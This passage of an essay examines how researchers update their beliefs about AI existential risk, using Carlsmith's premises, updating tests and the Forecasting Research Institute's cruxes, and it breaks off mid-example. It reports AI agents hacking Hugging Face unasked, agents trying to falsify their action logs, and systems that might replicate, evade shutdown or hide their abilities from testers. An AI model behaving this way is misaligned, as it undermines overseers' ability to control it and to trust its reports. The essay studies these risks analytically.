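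Carlsmith thinks that researchers' changes of mind aren't orderly, because their gut feelings don't match their explicit models. While working at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, he took the argument for AI risk seriously but couldn't picture the outcome. When he asked someone there how to imagine AI killing everyone, the answer was "whirling knives". At the time, he took his lack of alarm as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He now gives his gut feelings less weight, partly because they have sometimes changed in response to things he already knew. In 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI agents in a small simulated town, and felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But the paper told him almost nothing new, since a friend had predicted months earlier that intelligent agents would soon live in simulations, and Carlsmith had agreed.

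He shows what the gap could cost with the forecaster who expected to be at 20% if GPT-6 turned out "scary smart" but jumped to 50% when it did. Suppose that beforehand someone offers her $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and the sale will go through only if GPT-6 is scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her in that case, so she agrees. When GPT-6 arrives, she thinks the ticket is worth $50 and has to sell it for $30. (Nobody could really collect on such a bet, but the inconsistency would lead to bad choices about careers or research in the same way.)

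Carlsmith calls it a judgement call whether to trust the frightened later self. He usually trusts his future self more because that self will have more data. By the same reasoning, if he meets a very advanced system and finds it less frightening than he expected, he thinks he should trust that reaction over his present fear.

He also describes when people can expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction without having made a mistake. Usually they should expect to move towards what they already think is true, because the evidence will probably point that way. Sceptics about AI risk should therefore expect to become less worried over the years, and if they keep becoming more worried, something may be wrong with their estimates.

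There are exceptions, however, and Carlsmith takes one from the AI researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after the first mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will pass the first mile without seeing a sign and raise your estimate to 10%, even though you will probably survive. In the same way, someone who thinks very advanced AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to kill us can expect to become more worried as its arrival becomes certain, and calmer again once it turns out to be safe.

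This excuse covers only a small rise in credence. In the boat, the missing sign can explain a rise from 8% to 10%, but not a jump to 50%. The excuse also works only if you can't tell a big waterfall from a small one until late. Carlsmith expects at least some clues about the danger of AI to come earlier, though he is unsure in what order.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had read the essay at least twice without finding a clear thesis, and wondered whether it was meant as a personal reflection. Another reader disagreed that people should generally expect to move towards the truth. If a waterfall lies at the very end of a long river, every safe mile lowers your credence that it exists, so you move away from the truth until you go over. Similarly, someone who sees a 1% risk of catastrophe in each year until 2050, and none afterwards, will become less worried every year unless it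 happens. The reader acknowledged that the essay deals with such cases later. These cases show that we can infer little from a steady trend in someone's credence until we know when they expected the evidence to arrive.

A third objection is that the recent alarm may not have been predictable. Carlsmith writes that anyone who had followed the trends should not have been very surprised by the language models of 2023. A commenter recalled that around 2018 to 2021 some people had concluded from those trends that progress would have to slow down. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months, and models improved more for a given amount of computing than people had expected. Someone who had believed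 the earlier figures therefore had a good reason to become more worried, and only a record from the time could distinguish her from someone who was just slow to react emotionally.

Carlsmith's own record fails his test or comes close to failing it. He published his 5% estimate in 2021 and more than doubled it soon afterwards. When he published it, he should have thought a rise that large was less than 50% likely. He considers whether he had received enough new evidence to justify the change and concludes that he may just have been wrong, in which case it was "best to just say oops". Someone who fails the test should look for the mistake, but it may well be in the old credence, and they shouldn't keep that credence to look consistent.

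### Measuring whether someone changes her mind too much

Carlsmith also reports that his worry is unstable. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe sounds too specific to be likely. He suggests that such swings can be coherent if they average out. A commenter replied, and Carlsmith agreed, that repeated swings between the same two levels can't be coherent. If the credence in catastrophe starts at 20%, the chance that it ever reaches 30% is at most 20/30, or two thirds. From 30%, the chance that it falls back to 20% is at most 70/80, or seven eighths, because the credence in no catastrophe has to rise from 70% to 80%. Ten swings up and back therefore have a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about half a percent.

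Augenblick and Rabin developed a more general test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021). They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, p, and uncertainty as p(1−p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They prove that for a coherent reasoner, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. So people who keep changing their minds should, on average, also become more certain.

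The proof is short. If someone moves from p to a new credence r, a little algebra shows that

(r − p)² − [p(1−p) − r(1−r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

The left side is her movement minus her reduction in uncertainty. Because the average value of r is p, the right side averages zero. This holds for every step, so it also holds for any number of steps.

For example, suppose you will toss two fair coins and want to know whether both will land heads. You start at 25%, where your uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, you go to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If it lands tails, you go straight to 0%, a movement of 1/16. Each happens half the time, so your average movement is 3/16, the same as your initial uncertainty.

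Now take a researcher whose credence in an AI catastrophe goes from 10% to 25%, then to 15%, 30% and 20%.

| Step | Change | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 25% | +0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 25% to 15% | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 15% to 30% | +0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 30% to 20% | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Total movement | | 0.065 |

Over four changes of mind, her uncertainty rose from 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) to 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), so the reduction is −0.07. Her movement exceeds her reduction in uncertainty by 0.135, when the expected difference is zero.

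This one path proves little, because the equality holds only on average. By the commenter's method, the probability of the four changes is at most 10/25 × 75/85 × 15/30 × 70/80, or about 15%, so a coherent person could follow such a path without being very unlucky. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that for someone who starts at 10%, a single path is strong evidence of incoherence (at the usual 5% level) only if total movement exceeds about 1.64. This researcher's movement is a twenty-fifth of that. Augenblick and Rabin note that such cutoffs are conservative because they must hold for every kind of evidence a person might receive.

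But if many researchers produced paths like hers, we should suspect that they were overreacting. The main version of the test averages the excess movement over many independent paths. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 46 paths like hers. Independence is a serious problem here, because 46 AI researchers who all read about the same incident on the same day provide something closer to one observation than to 46.

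A researcher can avoid this by testing herself on forecasts of unrelated events. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal once they had removed very rapid price changes. Geopolitical forecasters who moved too much on one event also tended to do so on others, so moving too much seems to be a stable trait. If a researcher overreacts to news about elections and wars, she should suspect that she does the same with news about AI.

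The test can't identify the cause of the excess movement, which could come from treating new evidence as stronger than it is or from forgetting the starting credence. The right side of the equation shows that for someone below 50%, excess movement means that her credence rose more than it should have been expected to. That would happen if she overreacted to alarming news, or if she had started too low and was correcting the mistake. Large random errors in the credences she writes down, such as those caused by mood, also count as movement. If her worry varies from day to day, she could record a weekly average.

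Someone who changes their mind too little is much harder to detect. A sceptic whose credence starts at 1% and falls slightly each year shows almost no movement, but a coherent person who thought an event unlikely would revise the same way as it kept not happening.

### What warnings that have not come true are worth

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too strongly to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. They saw this in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most evidence about AI risk is probably weak. A common example is when a new model comes out and no disaster follows.

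Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* explains why such non-events should move people very little. Its example is whether sending new American weapons to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. On one theory, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance of this, and on a rival theory the chance is zero. The probability that three new types lead to no nuclear attack is 0.98³, or about 94%, on the first theory and 100% on the second. Someone who starts with even odds and sees this happen should move only to about 48.5% for the first theory and 51.5% for the second. Many commentators treated the three non-events as proof that the first theory was wrong.

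Alexander thinks people make the same mistake about AI. During the debate over SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety, some critics pointed out that people had worried about models trained with 10^23 calculations, then 10^24, and were now worrying about 10^25, although the earlier models had been safe. He compares this to a patient who takes ever larger doses of an untested drug and mocks the doctor each time nothing happens. The doctor only said that each dose might be dangerous, and at some dose it will be.

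Whether this defends AI warnings depends on how confident the people who gave them were. If they meant a 2% chance of disaster with each model, three safe models lower the probability of their theory from 50% to 48.5%, as above. If they meant 50%, it falls to 11%, and if they meant 90%, to 0.1%. Alexander makes the same point with "Penny Panic", who insists before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. People should lose trust in her quickly if she gives a 90% chance each time, but only slowly if she gives 2%. Many warnings about AI came without a number, so the people who gave them can claim afterwards that they meant 2%, and critics can claim that they meant 90%.

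The drug comparison also assumes that the harm is certain to appear at some level, which sceptics can dispute. Every drug is toxic at some dose, and Alexander finds it almost as certain that AI will eventually be able to do things like hack important systems. The Hugging Face incident later supported him on hacking, and the years in which models could not do it were poor evidence that they never would. But it isn't certain that there is any level of capability at which AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A sceptic can accept that more powerful models are more dangerous and still think that the risk of existential catastrophe stays near zero. Each safe generation then slightly favours her view.

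Those slight gains have to count. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher in 2018 who would accept evidence as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. This violates the expected-credence rule. Suppose someone at 10% thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious incident this year, which would move her to 20%. If the year passes without one, she has to move down to about 9.5%, so that the average of the two outcomes, 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 9.5%, stays at about 10%. Small changes like this add up. If the more worrying theory implies a 2% chance of disaster each time, it takes about 34 safe events to halve that theory's odds.

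### Why forecast dates move later

Forecasts of when something will happen also change as time passes without it happening. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new kind of AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035. Her median, the date by which she thinks there is a 50% chance it will have arrived, is the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, she has to spread her probability over the remaining eight years, and her median moves to the end of 2031. She has made no mistake, even though she could have predicted this change. The delay is balanced by the 20% chance that the AI would have arrived in the first two years, which would have brought the date forward.

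How fast a forecaster's median arrival date moves depends on the shape of her forecast. If she gives the AI the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived already, her median moves one year later for every year that passes without it. With a yearly chance of about 3.4%, she will always say that the AI is twenty years away, and she will be coherent each time. If she thinks the yearly chance is highest in the near future, her median will move later by more than a year for every year that passes.

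Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has asked forecasters to predict when a system that can pass a fixed set of tests will be announced. The median forecast has moved both earlier and later over time. The Decoder reported in July 2023 that it was about 25 years earlier than it had been in early 2020.

| When people looked | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 |
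| August 2025 | April 2027 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 |

In the eleven months from August 2025 to July 2026, forecasters' median date for a qualifying AI system moved sixteen months later. Waiting alone should have moved it further, so the shift doesn't show that they became more pessimistic about AI progress. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance to a date before 9 January 2026, 50% to one before 19 April 2027 and 75% to one before 5 June 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026. No qualifying system had appeared by then, so removing that 36% should have moved the median to about July 2029. A smoother curve would make this only a couple of months earlier. The actual median was August 2028, so forecasters probably saw other evidence that made them expect the system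 sooner.

Other explanations are possible. The group of forecasters changed a little over the year. Some forecasters may also think that a qualifying system already exists but hasn't been confirmed, so they have no reason to drop the probability they gave to past dates. In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of a date before 23 September 2026. This is coherent, because people may only later agree that an earlier system met the conditions.

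The change from July to October 2026 is easier to interpret. The median moved almost a year earlier, and the passage of time alone can't explain that. Forecasters must have received new evidence, reconsidered the old evidence or decided that an existing system might qualify.

To separate drift from error, a forecaster should keep her whole range of dates, work out where waiting alone would have taken her median, and compare that with her actual median. One difference could be due to news. But after several surprises in the same direction, she should have expected the next one and revised further at once. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds such a pattern over the previous eighteen months, in which most forecasters, himself included, expected progress to be slower than it was. AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 update, which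 brought its dates forward, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Revising both ways is a good sign, though it doesn't prove that each revision was the right size. Augenblick and Rabin's test can't check the size of these revisions, because it relies on credences lying between 0 and 1, and dates have no such limits. A ten-year jump may be enormous for one forecaster and small for another who thought the AI could arrive at any time in the next two centuries.

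## Finding earlier questions that bear on the large one

A researcher can change her mind in an orderly way while her credence stays far from the truth. To find out before 2100 whether she is getting closer to the truth, she needs smaller questions that bear on the large claim. She can split the claim into premises and examine each one, or look for cruxes (questions whose answers would change her credence) that resolve within a few years.

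### Splitting the claim into premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and permanently take power from humans. He split this catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to reach his original estimate of 5%.

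| What has to happen by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
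| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He later raised the total to more than 10%. He defines an existential catastrophe as anything that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which includes some outcomes short of extinction.

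A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith about one premise can replace his number and recalculate the product. A reader who thinks it 80% likely that safe systems will be much harder to build, and agrees with him about everything else, gets 10%. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

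Premises also help people find out where they disagree. In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. (Here the term meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.)

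The two groups nearly agreed on Carlsmith's first premise. The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics thought it more likely that people would develop such AI without using it widely (20% against 4%), but this explains very little of the gap between their forecasts of extinction. The worried group gave a 12% chance that powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave about 0.02%. In Carlsmith's terms, they disagreed mainly about whether AI systems would seek power against our wishes and whether they could take all of it. The sceptics saw little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and thought that killing everyone would be very hard.

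Once researchers have split a claim into parts, they can also look for evidence about each part. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a list of claims similar to Carlsmith's and adds the precondition that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from use. Researchers can test current models for this ability, but they can't test Carlsmith's sixth premise the same way, since it is largely about what makes a future valuable.

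### The objection that many stages push the answer down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has criticised arguments of this form as the "multiple stage fallacy". People are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so the final probability depends on how many premises the argument is split into. Someone who gives every premise 80% will get 51% from three premises, 26% from six and 7% from twelve, even if all three lists describe the same catastrophe.

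It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise, a trillion dollars of damage, a 65% chance because he has already supposed that people have strong incentives to build these systems and that safe ones are much harder to make. Someone who forgot those suppositions might say 20%, which would lower the total from 5.1% to 1.6%. The product also leaves out catastrophes that happen even if a premise is false, as when someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than because of a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these.

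In a study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one sceptic gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe when answering directly, then got about a hundredth of that after working through a series of questions from Carlsmith. The sceptic concluded that the direct answer had been too high, partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, and halved it to 0.1%. But we can't tell from this which method had gone wrong.

Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do need many conditions. He also rewrote his argument with three premises: the systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and unsafe ones disempower humanity badly enough to be an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. This agreement is weak support because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones and, as he admits, was used to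 thinking in six steps.

Another answer from the worried participants was that survival also requires many things to go right. If it took six successes, each 80% likely, we would have only a 26% chance of surviving. So splitting lowers the probability of whichever outcome is split. A researcher can guard against this by estimating the whole claim directly before she splits it. If the two estimates are far apart, she should look for the mistake before trusting either.

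### How much a crux is worth

Few of Carlsmith's premises will be settled soon, so they give a researcher little feedback. Rosenberg and colleagues, mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute (which ran the 2022 tournament), therefore asked their participants for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Nearly all of these questions would resolve by 2030.

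A good crux must have an uncertain answer that could change someone's credence. The median sceptic would raise their credence from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two large disasters within three years, the second much bigger than the first. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance by 2030, so a sceptic will probably learn almost nothing by waiting to see whether it happens.

Value of information combines the two requirements. It is the amount by which a person expects the answer to change her credence. Let U be the large claim and C the event that the crux asks about. To measure the distance from an old credence p to a new one q, the institute uses a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

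D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average distance she expects to move:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

The logarithms (to base 10) give more weight to changes in small credences. The institute chose them because many participants had very low credences, and it thinks a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Under the formula, the second rise is still about nine times as large as the first, compared with thirty times in percentage points. One common way to score a forecaster is to take the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If q is the better credence, D is how much she can expect that score to improve by using q instead of p.

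No crux can tell her more than an oracle who knows whether the catastrophe will happen. The oracle's answer is worth −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p), so one can express any crux as a share of that maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two examples:

| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Credence now | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Credence if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
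| Credence if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Value of asking the oracle | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

For the worried person, the event is good news, perhaps a breakthrough in making AI safe. Her belief moves a distance of 0.0536 if it happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or 0.0127. The sceptic's crux removes less uncertainty in absolute terms, because someone at 1% has less to remove, but it removes a larger share of it.

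These shares, roughly 5% and 10%, match what the median participant in each group could expect from their own most informative question. They probably overstate how well the method works, because each person's figure is the highest of several dozen rough estimates. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the best single one for a whole group had a much smaller share. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030, with a median share of 2.4%. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030, with a share of 1.2%. So each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. That may be reasonable, since those people would presumably have seen new evidence, but it doesn't tell us what that evidence would be.

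Some questions had no informational value for the median person in either group, including whether the American economy will grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government will require tests of AI systems before release. People who disagree about AI risk are unlikely to change each other's minds by arguing about next year's growth figures.

### Checking that the numbers fit together

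The expected-credence rule applies to every crux. The worried person's two possible credences, weighted by how likely they are, must add up to her starting credence: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. For the sceptic, 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% gives 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues used the rule to find contradictions. They asked for a person's credence in catastrophe, the probability of the crux, and the credence if the crux came true. They then worked out the fourth number themselves:

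P(U given not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U given C)] / P(not C)

If a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives a 20% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 10%, the fourth number, their estimate if the event doesn't happen, is negative, which is impossible. The organisers asked participants to revise such answers. They dropped six of the 647 sets because they were still impossible, and another seven because the fourth number was exactly 0% or 100%, which looked like a mistake.

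This failure rate is low, but the test is easy to pass. The organisers calculated the fourth number, so the average always came out right, even though a participant might not have agreed with that number. Someone working alone should estimate all four numbers and check whether they are consistent. If they aren't, at least one is wrong.

One sceptic found a contradiction in their own beliefs without using a formula. They had put the risk at 0.000001% and, during a call, wondered how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change that forecast. They thought the chance was about 50%, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low," wrote the sceptic, who multiplied the forecast by ten.

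### Which answers would bring two people closer

A crux can be very informative to one person and do nothing to settle her argument with another. Value of discrimination measures how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between their credences. The institute defines the gap between credences a and b by adding the distances in both directions:

gap(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

The value of discrimination is then the present gap minus the expected future one:

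VOD = gap now − [p × gap if C happens + (1 − p) × gap if it doesn't]

The two people usually disagree about how likely C is, so p has to be a compromise. Its odds are the square root of the product of their odds.

In the institute's example, Alice is 99% sure that AI will reach human level and puts the risk of doom at 60%. Bob gives each a 1% chance. If human-level AI arrived, Bob would raise his risk estimate to 60%, and if it didn't, he would lower it to 0.4%. Alice would stay at 60% either way. Their present gap of 1.28 would therefore fall to zero if the AI arrived and grow to 1.53 if it didn't. Their compromise probability that it will arrive is 50%, so the expected gap is about 0.77. The value of discrimination is the expected reduction in the gap, about 0.5, or some 40% of their present disagreement.

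The value can also be negative, as it was for the question about the five safety researchers, which means that the answer is expected to widen the disagreement. Riley, a worried participant (all the names are aliases), was at 30% and would go to 15% if the researchers became less worried, and to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, was at 0.0000001% and would not move either way. Because Claire thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds, the institute's formula gives an expected gap of about 33 points, up from 30.

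### Whether testers will find dangerous abilities by 2030

The best shared crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, one of two versions of this question would reduce their disagreement more than any other question.

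The median worried participant thought such a finding 25% likely, and the median sceptic thought it 1% likely. The finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as typical of the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. If METR found nothing, the median worried participant's estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to about 23%.

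The pair in the middle of the ranking were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was worried:

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Probability that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Credence if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Credence if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake are 22.7 points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would move much further than Blake. Without one, the gap would shrink to about 19. Using a compromise probability of 22% in the formula, the expected reduction in their disagreement is 5.35%, which the institute converts into a new gap of 21.5 points. A plain weighted average gives 21.7 points; the figures differ because the formula uses a logarithmic scale. This was among the best results in the study, but almost all of the disagreement would remain.

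Even that small gain depends on whose probability one uses. By Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, which is no change. Under the expected-credence rule, Yael can't expect to move towards Blake on average. By Blake's 15%, the gap would shrink to 20.9 points. The expected agreement therefore comes entirely from their different forecasts of what METR will find, and the crux is useful mainly as a bet between them. If 2030 passes without a finding, Yael should move somewhat towards Blake's view, and Blake can work out how far from the numbers they both wrote down in 2023.

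Some worried participants would become less worried if METR did find these abilities. Ume's estimate would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a dangerous system clever enough to pass such a test would probably also be clever enough not to reveal itself, so a system that passed would most likely be a safe one demonstrating its abilities. Ume gave only a 6% chance that METR would find them, so Ume's estimate should rise to about 64% if nobody finds anything. Zoe would be slightly reassured because a finding would show that people were testing well. Riley thought a finding would make governments more likely to respond but would also mean that powerful AI was closer, and didn't know which effect would be larger.

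The attack on Hugging Face is relevant to this crux but does not resolve it. Hacking is one way to acquire resources. OpenAI's agents also tried to falsify the logs of their actions, and agents that can do this are harder to switch off. But a positive answer requires a finding that models can do all three things, and breaking into a company does not show that an agent could copy itself to new machines and keep running while people tried to stop it.

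Someone can still update on a crux before it resolves. Suppose the incident persuades both Yael and Blake that a positive finding from METR is now 50% likely, and tells them nothing else about the risk. Yael's probability of catastrophe should move to the midpoint of 30.5% and 19.4%, about 25%, and Blake's to 0.21%. They would then be further apart about catastrophe than before, even though they agree on how likely the METR finding is.

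### Unstable answers, ambiguous wording and overlapping questions

All of this relies on people knowing how they would react to news they haven't had yet. Carlsmith's imagined forecaster got this wrong about GPT-6. Nobody will know how well the participants did until 2030, when most of their questions resolve, but there are signs that their answers were unstable.

The organisers asked some questions twice, first giving participants about ten minutes to forecast and later about an hour. One of these was the question about two AI disasters of increasing size. In the quick version, the median worried participant would have gone up to 37% if the disasters happened. In the longer version, which had the same thresholds, the median was 17%, below the 25% at which the group started. People who thought longer may have remembered that disasters can bring regulation, but with eleven people in the group,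 the reversal may also be chance.

Another pair of questions concerned a list of twelve proposed American AI policies. Given ten minutes, the median sceptic gave a 15% chance that at least four would be in place by 2030. When the organisers later asked about at least five by the end of 2030, the median sceptic said 50%, even though five is harder to reach than four. The worried group moved the other way, from 65% to 36%. Before calculating anything from a predicted update, a researcher should make the prediction twice, some weeks apart.

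Participants also reacted to details of wording that had little to do with the underlying issue. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources whatever their final goals. But the median person in each group would learn nothing from a question about whether scientists had published four peer-reviewed examples of this, partly because some expected such examples anyway. In the METR question, "evade being deactivated" could mean starting a new copy at another cloud company whenever someone shuts one down, or surviving a determined search by governments. A forecaster who assumes the easier meaning should think evasion more likely and react less if it happens.

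A question about economic growth shows how much a definition can change an answer. The institute asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. This was the most informative question for the worried group, with a median share of 9%. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four neither. Vincent's risk estimate would rise to 60%, because AI that can transform the economy is probably also powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella's would fall to 1%, because the rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that fast would show that people had managed to control very powerful systems. Without that rule, Stella might have agreed with Vincent.

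The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to tell whether a question has resolved. One of the sceptics' more informative questions was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it had sought power. The agents' behaviour seems to qualify as power-seeking, because the list of qualifying behaviour includes hacking that nobody asked for. But whether the question has resolved also depends on whether stopping the agents, or stopping a test, counts as disabling the system. People who agree on every fact of the incident could still disagree about whether it is something they had promised to update on.

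Finally, cruxes overlap. If two questions would each give a person 5% of the possible information, together they may not give 10%. An AI that can copy itself and avoid being switched off is probably also good at writing AI software, so after learning about one ability she would be less surprised by the other, and treating them as separate would count the same evidence twice. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for credences that depended on several answers at once, so we can't tell from their results how much of the disagreement all the questions together would remove.

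A conditional tree deals with this by putting the questions in order. To build one, a researcher starts with the question that resolves first and draws a branch for each answer. On each branch, she supposes that the answer is true and asks what she would most want to know next. Some of the cruxes that Rosenberg and colleagues considered came from AI experts who took part in the institute's conditional tree project.

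Suppose her estimate for the large question is 10% (the numbers are invented). She thinks there is a 30% chance that METR will find the dangerous abilities by 2028, which would raise her estimate to 20%. Otherwise it would fall to 5.7%. Her next question is whether developers will have a reliable way to control such systems by 2030. If METR has found the abilities, she thinks a yes is 40% likely. A yes would lower her estimate to 8%, and a no would raise it to 28%. If METR has found nothing, the answer would change her estimate only slightly, to either 5% or 6.4%.

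She can see from the tree that research on control is worth following closely if METR finds something, and much less so if it doesn't. She can also add up the values of information, because each new credence already includes the earlier answers. The METR question gives her about 7% of the maximum and the question about control another 3%, for a total of about 10%. But every further question doubles the number of branches. Ten questions in a row would produce 1,024 possible futures, far more than anyone could think about carefully, so a useful tree has to be short.

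## Writing reasoning so that others can check it

A researcher who has drawn a tree of cruxes can see which questions her 10% estimate depends on, but her readers need her to write this down in a way that lets them find the weak points. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published *Reasoning Transparency*, a guide to writing this way. It is meant to help readers work out how far to change their minds.

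An author should open with a summary of the main conclusions, each linked to the section that argues for it, so that a reader who doubts only one can go straight to that section. The author should also say early which considerations matter most. Muehlhauser criticises his own report on carbohydrates and obesity for not making clear that randomised trials had influenced his conclusion most. A critic could have spent hours disputing evidence that he barely relied on.

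He also recommends that authors state, for each major claim, how confident they are and what supports it. "Likely" is good enough for a side remark, but readers interpret such words differently, so a probability is better for a claim that carries the conclusion. Open Philanthropy gave one for a premise of its own work on AI: at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years, held with moderate robustness, and at least 1%, held with high robustness. The guide lists about eighteen kinds of support. These five matter most for writing about AI risk:

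| Support | How an author might mark it | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Own calculation | "0.6 × 25%" | Change an input and recalculate |
| Source read in full | "I read the report; see page 12" | Look up the page |
| Source skimmed, or known second-hand | "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" | Read the original before relying on it |
| An expert's word | "A security engineer told me" | Ask what the expert knows, and who else is quoting her |
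| Intuition | "This is a guess" | Ask what experience it comes from |

The wording for the second-hand source comes from Muehlhauser, who notes that scientific papers rarely contain anything like it. Authors can also describe how they worked. In one review, he told readers that he had spent less than an hour on it. In a long report on consciousness, he warned that he had held his four main assumptions before he started, so readers shouldn't take them as findings. Someone who went into AI safety because she was already worried could give the same warning.

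Making reasoning easy to check takes time. Muehlhauser's model of thoroughness is a review of a malaria charity by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The review has 125 endnotes and archived copies of most sources. He thinks most authors shouldn't go that far, and should save their effort for the claims that matter most.

### One paragraph, before and after

Suppose Nora, the reader who had expected something like the Hugging Face attack, writes this (both versions are invented):

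> We are losing control of AI agents. The Hugging Face attack showed that companies can't contain their own systems, and many experts are worried. Agents keep getting better at hacking, so a serious loss of control is quite likely in the next few years.

After reading Muehlhauser's guide, she rewrites it:

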